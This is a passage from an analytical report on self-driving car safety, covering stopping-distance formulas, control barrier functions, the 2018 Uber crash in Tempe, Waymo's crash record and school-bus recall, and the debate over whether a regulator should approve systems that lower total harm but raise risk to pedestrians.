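| 20 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 49 km/h |

Driving even slightly too fast makes a large difference. Under the assumptions in the first row, a car travelling at 40 km/h would still be moving at 28 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

The pedestrian could also step out later, when the car is closer. At 1 metre, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 6 km/h, and this falls to zero as the car reaches the end of the parked vehicle. A car that must always be able to stop for anyone who might step out could therefore never drive past a parked vehicle.

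To get past, the car has to assume something about how fast pedestrians move. Suppose there are $g$ metres between the side of the parked vehicle and the path of the car, and a pedestrian crosses this gap at speed $u$. If the car is too close to stop, its front may still get past before the pedestrian reaches its path. For this to work whenever the pedestrian steps out, the car must be able to cover its own stopping distance, at constant speed, in no more than $g/u$ seconds:

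$$\rho + \frac{v}{2b} \le \frac{g}{u}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le 2b\left(\frac{g}{u} - \rho\right).$$

The next table again uses a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s².

| Gap beside the parked vehicle | Pedestrian's speed | Highest speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m/s (slow walk) | 25 km/h |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 8 km/h |
| 1 m | 2.7 m/s (run) | None |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 42 km/h |
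| 2 m | 2.7 m/s | 12 km/h |

If a child might run out and the gap is 1 metre, no speed is low enough. Moving over by a metre helps more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. The calculation also somewhat understates the risk, because it leaves out pedestrians who walk into the side of the car and assumes that the car always chooses correctly between stopping and carrying on.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list a child behind a parked car among the situations that call for caution. But they reject the rule that a car should expect the worst possible road user everywhere it can't see, because the car would drive far too defensively. Somebody therefore has to choose the maximum running speed the formula should assume for a hidden child, and that choice balances the car's progress against the risk to pedestrians, much as a weight does.

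### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is another way to calculate a limit for each moment. It starts from a safety margin $h$, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the clearance that the car must keep. The situation is safe while $h$ is at least zero. The rule is that the margin may shrink only in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

If $k$ is 0.5 per second, the car may shrink a 10-metre margin at up to 5 m/s and a 2-metre margin at up to 1 m/s. At a margin of zero, it may not come any closer, so the margin can approach zero but never fall below it.

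A planner usually controls acceleration rather than speed, so the rule has to apply twice. For a stationary pedestrian straight ahead, the first application requires $kh - v$ to be at least zero, where $v$ is the car's speed. Applying the same rule to that quantity, with a second constant $k_2$, limits the acceleration $a$:

$$a \le k_2\,(kh - v) - kv$$

With $k = 0.5$, $k_2 = 1$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when the margin is 40 metres. At 30 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 20 metres it must brake at 5 m/s² or harder. Software can compare any planner's proposed acceleration with this limit and, if it is too high, use the nearest allowed acceleration instead.

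Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a rulebook of eight ranked rules. The highest rule is to keep clear of pedestrians, by a distance that grows with the car's speed, and the lowest is to stay above a minimum speed. At each time step, the controller looks for the gentlest braking and steering that follows the lane and satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, it relaxes the minimum-speed rule and tries again. Next it relaxes lane keeping and smoothness instead, which share a rank, and then all three together, before relaxing any higher rule.

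Breaking a relaxed rule still adds a penalty, with a larger weight for a higher-ranked rule. This brings back weighted trade-offs between the relaxed rules, but the controller cannot break a rule that is still in force to reduce these penalties.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to judge a given path. A path fails if the controller can find one that ranks higher. They tested this in three simulated scenes, each with a moving vehicle. The table lists every rule that each path broke, with each violation scored from 0 to 1.

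| Scene | Path being judged | Better path found |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, one parked vehicle | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| Two pedestrians, two parked vehicles | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, clearance from moving vehicles 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| Two pedestrians, one of them just out of a parked vehicle | Lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving vehicles 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

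All three judged paths failed, but Xiao and colleagues had drawn them by hand, so the test doesn't show that the controller drives better than people or a learned planner. A path also fails if the alternative is only slightly better, which they acknowledge could reject too many paths. More usefully, the controller found a path that kept clear of every pedestrian in each scene, though there were only three scenes and it was given the pedestrians' positions.

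In the third scene, the controller's first solution was to stop behind the parked vehicle. This broke only the lowest rule, so it ranked best. Xiao and colleagues thought the behaviour might be undesirable, so they overrode their ranking and also relaxed lane keeping and smoothness, which let the car drive round the vehicle.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

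| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or travelling along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round it |
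| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Without that record, it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

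#### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber had limited its system's braking to 7 m/s², and braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a crash needed more than this, the system waited for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as the limits allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

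At that rate of build-up, the system would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, but it had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. Police estimated that the car could brake at 9 m/s² on that road. Braking at that rate from the start would have been just enough to stop in time, but real brakes don't reach full strength instantly.

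Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Press accounts have suggested that Uber wanted a smoother ride for passengers, but the NTSB's findings do not include that motive. The agency did find that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking as a separate safety check, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo's system could detect pedestrians, but its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably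 optimistic.

The braking rules were one of several failures in the crash. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept the record of an object's movement when it reclassified the object, and accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross anywhere.

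Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's assessment of its own software is right, better perception would have helped more than stronger emergency braking, because the car could have slowed down early enough to avoid an emergency.

### Where the guarantees stop

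The Tempe crash shows why a safety check needs reliable information about the car's surroundings. If an RSS check had received the same data as Uber's planner, it would have had little reason to act until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system first placed Herzberg in the car's path. The car was then about 28 metres away. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 37 metres to stop and would still have hit her at about 40 km/h. The RSS proof would remain valid, because it assumes that the car has correct positions for everyone around it.

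A check that uses its own sensors, as Volvo's did, can catch some of the planner's mistakes, but it can also make its own. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, it endangers people in the cars behind. Uber had some reason to worry about this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show how often needless braking was the cause.

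Developers therefore face pressure to weaken a check that raises false alarms, or a limit so strict that the car can't get anywhere. A car that assumes a running child is hidden behind every parked vehicle will often slow to a crawl or stop. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but that was at 40 km/h or less, where the car needs much less distance to stop.

RSS also does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes its promise as never causing an accident, and accepts that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed and assume the pedestrian will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out too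 late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

A human driver might slow down for a child at that kerb, but RSS doesn't require the car to. A company could satisfy RSS on every trip while its cars kept hitting pedestrians who made mistakes. To find out whether this is happening, somebody has to count everyone the cars hit, whoever was at fault.

But under RSS, a car can be responsible for a collision even if the pedestrian broke the law. If someone without right of way enters the road while the car can still stop, the car must brake. Herzberg was crossing illegally, but she was already on the road when Uber's car was 107 metres away, so the car would have been responsible under RSS.

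It is less clear how well such checks work with the learned planners that now lead the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues tested a controller that followed the middle of a lane, and no study described here compares a learned planner's collisions with and without a barrier function or an RSS check. The planner and the check could interact badly. Zhu and colleagues found that some planners trained for a high score did well with one method of carrying out their plans and badly with another. A check that keeps replacing a planner's actions also changes how its plans are carried out, and may put the car in situations that were rare in the planner's training. A developer would need to test the planner and the check together and record how often the check overrides the planner, because the collision count could be low even if the planner keeps driving at pedestrians and the check has to stop the car.

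## Do total crash records on real roads hide particular harms?

Yes, total crashes can fall while crashes with pedestrians rise, and a crash record leaves out dangerous driving that hits nobody. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes pedestrian and cyclist crashes separately, and its cars have far fewer of both than human drivers over the same distance. But in the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so these incidents do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

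### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash count with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
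|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Pedestrian, any injury | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84% to −97% |
| Cyclist, any injury | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| Motorcyclist, any injury | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63% to −92% |
| Front-to-rear, any injury | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36% to −58% |

The counts in the first two rows are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals based on Waymo's counts. They leave out uncertainty in the human figures, so they are slightly too narrow.

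Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo includes injuries to anyone inside or outside the car and, unlike NAVSIM, counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of distance driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road where its cars operate, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figures for injury crashes to allow for this.

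#### Why the breakdown matters

Pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so a reader can learn little about them from the total. If Waymo's cars had injured pedestrians as often as human drivers do, and nothing else had changed, the company could still have reported 74% fewer injury crashes. If they had injured pedestrians twice as often as human drivers do, it could have reported 65% fewer. Waymo's separate count of pedestrian crashes rules out both possibilities, which is a strength of its record.

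The breakdown also shows that the cars do less well on front-to-rear crashes, which fell by only 48% and account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include any in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

In an earlier, peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) also divided crashes by type, using eleven types over 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. The advantage has therefore persisted while the distance has grown almost fivefold.

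*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, without using mileage. It covers every company that files driverless crash reports with NHTSA. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes falls. In Waymo's figures, for example, the pedestrian share of injury crashes drops from about 9% to 4%. The study's results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But shares don't measure how often cars crash. A fleet that halved every other type of crash and hit just as many pedestrians would have a higher pedestrian share without being any more dangerous to pedestrians.

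### Criticism of the benchmark

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark, and the company benefits from a good result, but it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete, according to Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*.

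One objection is that the average human driver is an easy benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers cover. It also says it knows of no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that cover enough kinds of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a narrower 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Uber drivers seem a fairer benchmark for robotaxis because they do the same job in the same city.

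The average also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims to test how much this matters. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, at least when all kinds of injuries are counted together.

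The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that reporting may differ from city to city. Dropping the correction would reduce the expected number of pedestrian crashes from 93 to about 63. If sober, attentive drivers also had half as many pedestrian crashes as the average driver (an invented figure), the expected number would fall to about 32, and Waymo's 7 would still be 78% lower.

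The overall percentage is more sensitive to the human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 28% higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but it is 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco. Most of the difference between those two percentages comes from the human rates, which are 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco.

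Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results may not carry over to other roads. On those mapped roads, the benchmark for pedestrian injuries would have to be about 13 times too high to erase Waymo's advantage, and none of these objections implies an error close to that size.

### How much driving it takes to rule out a rare harm

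Seven pedestrian crashes are enough to show a large difference from 93, but some harms are so rare that even a safe record is hard to interpret. Suppose that a harm occurs at random, at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of no such event in $E$ miles is $e^{-rE}$. For a record without any events to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a fleet with that rate must have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

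$$e^{-rE} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works as follows for a new robotaxi fleet that has never injured a pedestrian.

1. Human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.343 per million miles.
2. To show that its rate is below the human one, the fleet must drive $3/0.343 = 8.7$ million miles without injuring a pedestrian.
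3. To show that its rate is below a tenth of the human one, it must drive 87 million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

Comparing death rates takes far longer. If human drivers killed one pedestrian per 500 million miles (a round figure for illustration), Waymo's fleet would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate was lower. That is more than five times its total so far, and would take another six years at the pace at which Waymo added miles between March and June 2026, about 50 million a quarter. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 2.4 billion miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to publish a separate result for fatal crashes of any kind. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that people commonly regard the accident-free driving needed to demonstrate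 a tolerable rate as unaffordable.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A release used for nine weeks and 18 million miles, for example, would have about 0.5 pedestrian injury crashes at the fleet's average rate. A release twice as dangerous to pedestrians would have about one, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. A single extra crash would hardly be noticeable in the combined record.

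Waymo combines crash data from its software releases because separating the data by release would leave too few crashes in each to compare. It uses separate tests to decide whether a release is ready, but outsiders can't tell from the combined crash record whether the current software is as safe as earlier releases.

### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop arm.

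NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought other incidents had very likely occurred.

In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. Its lawyer wrote that in one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. In December, the district said Waymo had refused to suspend operations, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

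#### The recall

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that it designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

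Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, which, in rulebook terms, corrects the order of two rules.

The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A crash rate therefore couldn't reveal the problem, because it would have been zero even if calculated separately for pedestrians or for children near school buses. People found the violations because a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video, cameras on the Austin buses recorded the cars going past, and Waymo's engineers noticed an increase in such events in October.

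The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. The rule of three applies to incidents as well as miles, so 32 passings without a collision show only that the chance of hitting somebody was below about 9% per passing. The true chance is probably much lower, partly because the cars could still detect and brake for children, but 32 incidents are too few to prove it.

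#### After the fix

Austin's school district reported five violations in November, after Waymo had changed its software, though the company was still installing the fix for part of that month. A clearer case of a violation after the update came on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This seems to be a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car didn't move off without human input.

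Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, and that they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. At 2,000 a week, there would have been about 40,000 encounters in the roughly 20 school weeks up to late January. Even if all 32 violations in Austin and Atlanta fell in that period, they would amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters. But Waymo hasn't said how many encounters involved a stopped bus with its lights flashing, and two school districts can't have recorded every violation in the country.

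Violations per mile is not a very useful measure here, because most miles involve no school bus. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by the number of encounters would give a rate for comparing software versions with each other or with human drivers.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as describing "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. A query is a request for answers, not a finding that the recall failed, but it can lead to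 a new recall.

Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Nearly a year passed between then and the query, including roughly 40 weeks of school. Even if violations had dropped to a third of their earlier weekly rate, there would still have been about 13 after the fix for every nine before it. The fleet was also driving about twice as far each week by spring 2026. The fix may have helped a good deal, but the later incidents show that it didn't end the violations.

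The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. A car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and the authorities act on it, so violations can occur without one. For example, the first known incident, on 22 September, didn't lead to a citation.

### The child in Santa Monica

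On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that she had minor injuries, so the crash presumably accounts for one of the seven pedestrian injuries in its record.

According to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by this comparison the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of the human driver's impact.

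If the model is right, this is good evidence that the car reacted quickly. But the comparison begins when the child appears, after the car's speed has already been set. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

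A small difference in speed could have mattered a lot, because under constant braking the distance needed to slow from speed $v_0$ to speed $v_1$ is proportional to $v_0^2 - v_1^2$.

1. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$.
2. Stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to $15^2 = 225$.

At 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped the car before it reached the girl. The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have arrived at a slightly different moment. But the example shows how a car can react better than a person and still approach too fast.

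It is less clear whether the car broke the speed limit. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, places the crash in a school zone on a street with a 25 mph limit. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school* (2026) adds that the car hit the girl about 40 feet past a zone boundary.

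Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph limit moments earlier. This is plausible, since a car travelling at 17 mph covers 40 feet in only 1.6 seconds, but the car may still have been accelerating after its turn. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion since.

### Harm after the impact, and speed without one

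NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo did after it hit the girl. What a car does after an impact can cause more harm than the impact itself, as a San Francisco crash showed in October 2023. A driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her 20 feet, techyes (2023) reported. Cruise suspended its operations nationwide afterward.

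A count of crashes with injured pedestrians would record one crash in San Francisco and one in Santa Monica. It would not distinguish a bump at under 6 mph from dragging someone along the road, or show that most of the avoidable harm may have come after the first impact. Recording severity separately for pedestrians would help distinguish the two crashes. Detecting harm after the first impact requires reconstructing what each car did after the collision.

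NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes another open case, in which a petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened petition DP26010 on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to investigate. It lists no crashes or injuries and has not confirmed the allegation. Tesla's crash rate would be a poor way to check the allegation, for the same reason that Waymo's could not reveal the school bus violations.

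### No proof of optimisation against crash rates

These cases involve harms or risks that were missing from a metric. Proxy failure through optimisation is a stronger claim, because it requires evidence that a developer trained or selected its software to improve the metric and that this made something else worse. Zhu and colleagues could test this in simulation because they could compare the same planners before and after training for a score.

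No such evidence exists for the cars in these cases. Waymo attributes the first school bus violations to a change in how its software predicted other road users. The violation on 12 January followed a person's wrong answer. Waymo may have tuned its cars to avoid holding up traffic, and this may have contributed to the problem, but none of the documents describes how it chose that behaviour or what scores it used. Waymo also says it does not use its comparison with human drivers to decide whether software is safe enough to release.

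The distinction affects the remedy. If Waymo had been optimising for a low crash rate at the expense of school bus safety, it would need to change what it optimises for. If the crash rate leaves out illegal passings, Waymo could count those as well, per encounter with a stopped bus, without changing how it calculates its crash rate.

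## What should a system have to pass besides a good total?

A system should also have to show that it doesn't raise the risk to people outside the car, and that it doesn't drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and others argue for such tests. Critics object that a system might fail them and still save lives overall. New United Nations rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 both compare automated driving with a careful human driver, but neither sets a separate numerical limit on harm to pedestrians.

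### Positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The second rule lets the state license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this "a positive balance of risks", and engineers now usually call the test positive risk balance.

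The test measures total harm, so a system can pass it while killing more pedestrians than human drivers do. These invented figures are deaths per billion miles.

| People killed | Human drivers | Automated system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| Everyone else | 10 | 3 | −70% |
| Total | 12 | 6 | −50% |

Over 10 billion miles, the system would save 70 people in cars and elsewhere on the road but kill 10 more pedestrians. Critics call this risk transfer, because part of the danger has moved from one group to another.

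The commission might not have approved this system. The commission's second rule makes a positive balance necessary but not sufficient, and puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". Under the fifth rule, cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The third rule is more lenient and allows residual risks if the balance is positive, but only if those risks are technologically unavoidable. If engineers could bring pedestrian deaths back down to 2, the third rule would not allow the extra death.

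The commission's ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, forbids offsetting victims against one another. It also prohibits the people who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. Opponents of the trade in the table can cite these prohibitions, but the rule is about a car that is already in an emergency, and a regulator who licenses a fleet doesn't know who will die. Supporters can cite the same rule because it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

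### Should a regulator approve it?

#### The cost of waiting

The case for approval is that human drivers would also harm people in the miles left to them. Suppose the fleet would drive 10 billion miles a year and fixing the pedestrian problem would take one year of engineering.

1. If the regulator approves the system now, 60 people die in the first year. After the fix, 50 die each year.
2. If the regulator waits for the fix, human drivers kill 120 people in the first year. After that, 50 die each year.

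Delaying release prevents 10 pedestrian deaths but leads to 70 other deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, modelled several release policies and found that releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In its sixth rule, the German commission similarly accepts that introducing such systems may be ethically mandated if they can reduce harm.

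The calculation assumes that somebody knows the death rates in advance, but measuring a rate of 2 or 3 pedestrian deaths per billion miles takes billions of miles of driving. Before release, a developer would have only predictions from simulation and from less serious incidents. The calculation also assumes that the fix arrives on time after approval, but a company that already has its licence has less reason to hurry.

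A regulator can also approve the system for only some uses. Suppose half the miles are on motorways without pedestrians, and the other deaths divide evenly between motorways and city streets.

| Where the system drives | Pedestrian deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Motorways only | 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Everywhere | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Releasing the system only on motorways saves 3.5 of the 6 lives and adds no risk to pedestrians. The dispute remains, because keeping the cars out of the city still means 2.5 more deaths per billion miles, on balance, than letting them in. But it is much smaller than the dispute between releasing the system everywhere and banning it.

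#### Risk to people who did not choose it

The strongest argument against approval is that it puts risk on pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, neither choose to ride nor benefit from the trip. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a good average therefore can't justify moving risk onto vulnerable people.

One reply is that most people both walk and ride. The system in the example halves the risk of dying on the road for somebody who does both in average proportions, so that person would be rational to vote for it even knowing that it raises the risk for pedestrians. The reply works for that person, but not for a child who walks to school or an adult who can't afford a robotaxi, because their risk rises by half.

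A better reply is that a strict ban on risk transfer can give absurd results. It would reject a system that cut total deaths, including pedestrian deaths, from 12 to 1 if the system made one small group, such as pedestrians on unlit rural roads, very slightly worse off. Almost any new technology makes some group worse off if the public is divided into small enough groups. So anyone who wants a rule against risk transfer has to name the groups it protects and say how large an increase in risk breaks it. Pedestrians and cyclists are an easy choice, since they are numerous, they lack the protection of a vehicle, and road authorities already count their injuries separately.

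#### Negligence

The second argument is about how the car causes harm. Suppose the extra pedestrian deaths happen because the car sometimes runs red lights. A human driver who killed somebody that way could not defend himself by pointing to 20 years of careful driving. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and that its maker should be held responsible when it breaches that duty.

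Making a company pay damages and correct a fault leaves its cars on the road. American defect law already works roughly like this. When Waymo's software drove past stopped school buses, the company's low crash rate did not remove the need for a recall. Defenders of the total can object that blame exists to make people more careful, that software doesn't fear punishment, and that a company may withdraw a system that was saving lives if each failure is expensive enough. That would be a serious objection to banning a system after its first negligent act, but it is a weaker one to requiring damages and a correction.

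The case for a separate pedestrian test seems stronger when the regulator can restrict where the cars drive, as it usually can. If it could only allow them everywhere or ban them entirely, giving up the 60 lives saved each year would be very hard to justify.

### Release decisions with several tests

The simplest alternative to one total is to require a minimum result in each area. Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars, sets a minimum in every area for each star level, so a car's weakest area can limit its overall rating. For many years, protection of vulnerable road users was one of four areas, along with adult occupants, child occupants and driver assistance.

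Suppose a car scores 45 for vulnerable road users and 95, 90 and 90 in the other three areas. Its average is 80, which looks good. But if the top rating required at least 60 in each area (an invented minimum), the car would not qualify, however well it protected its occupants.

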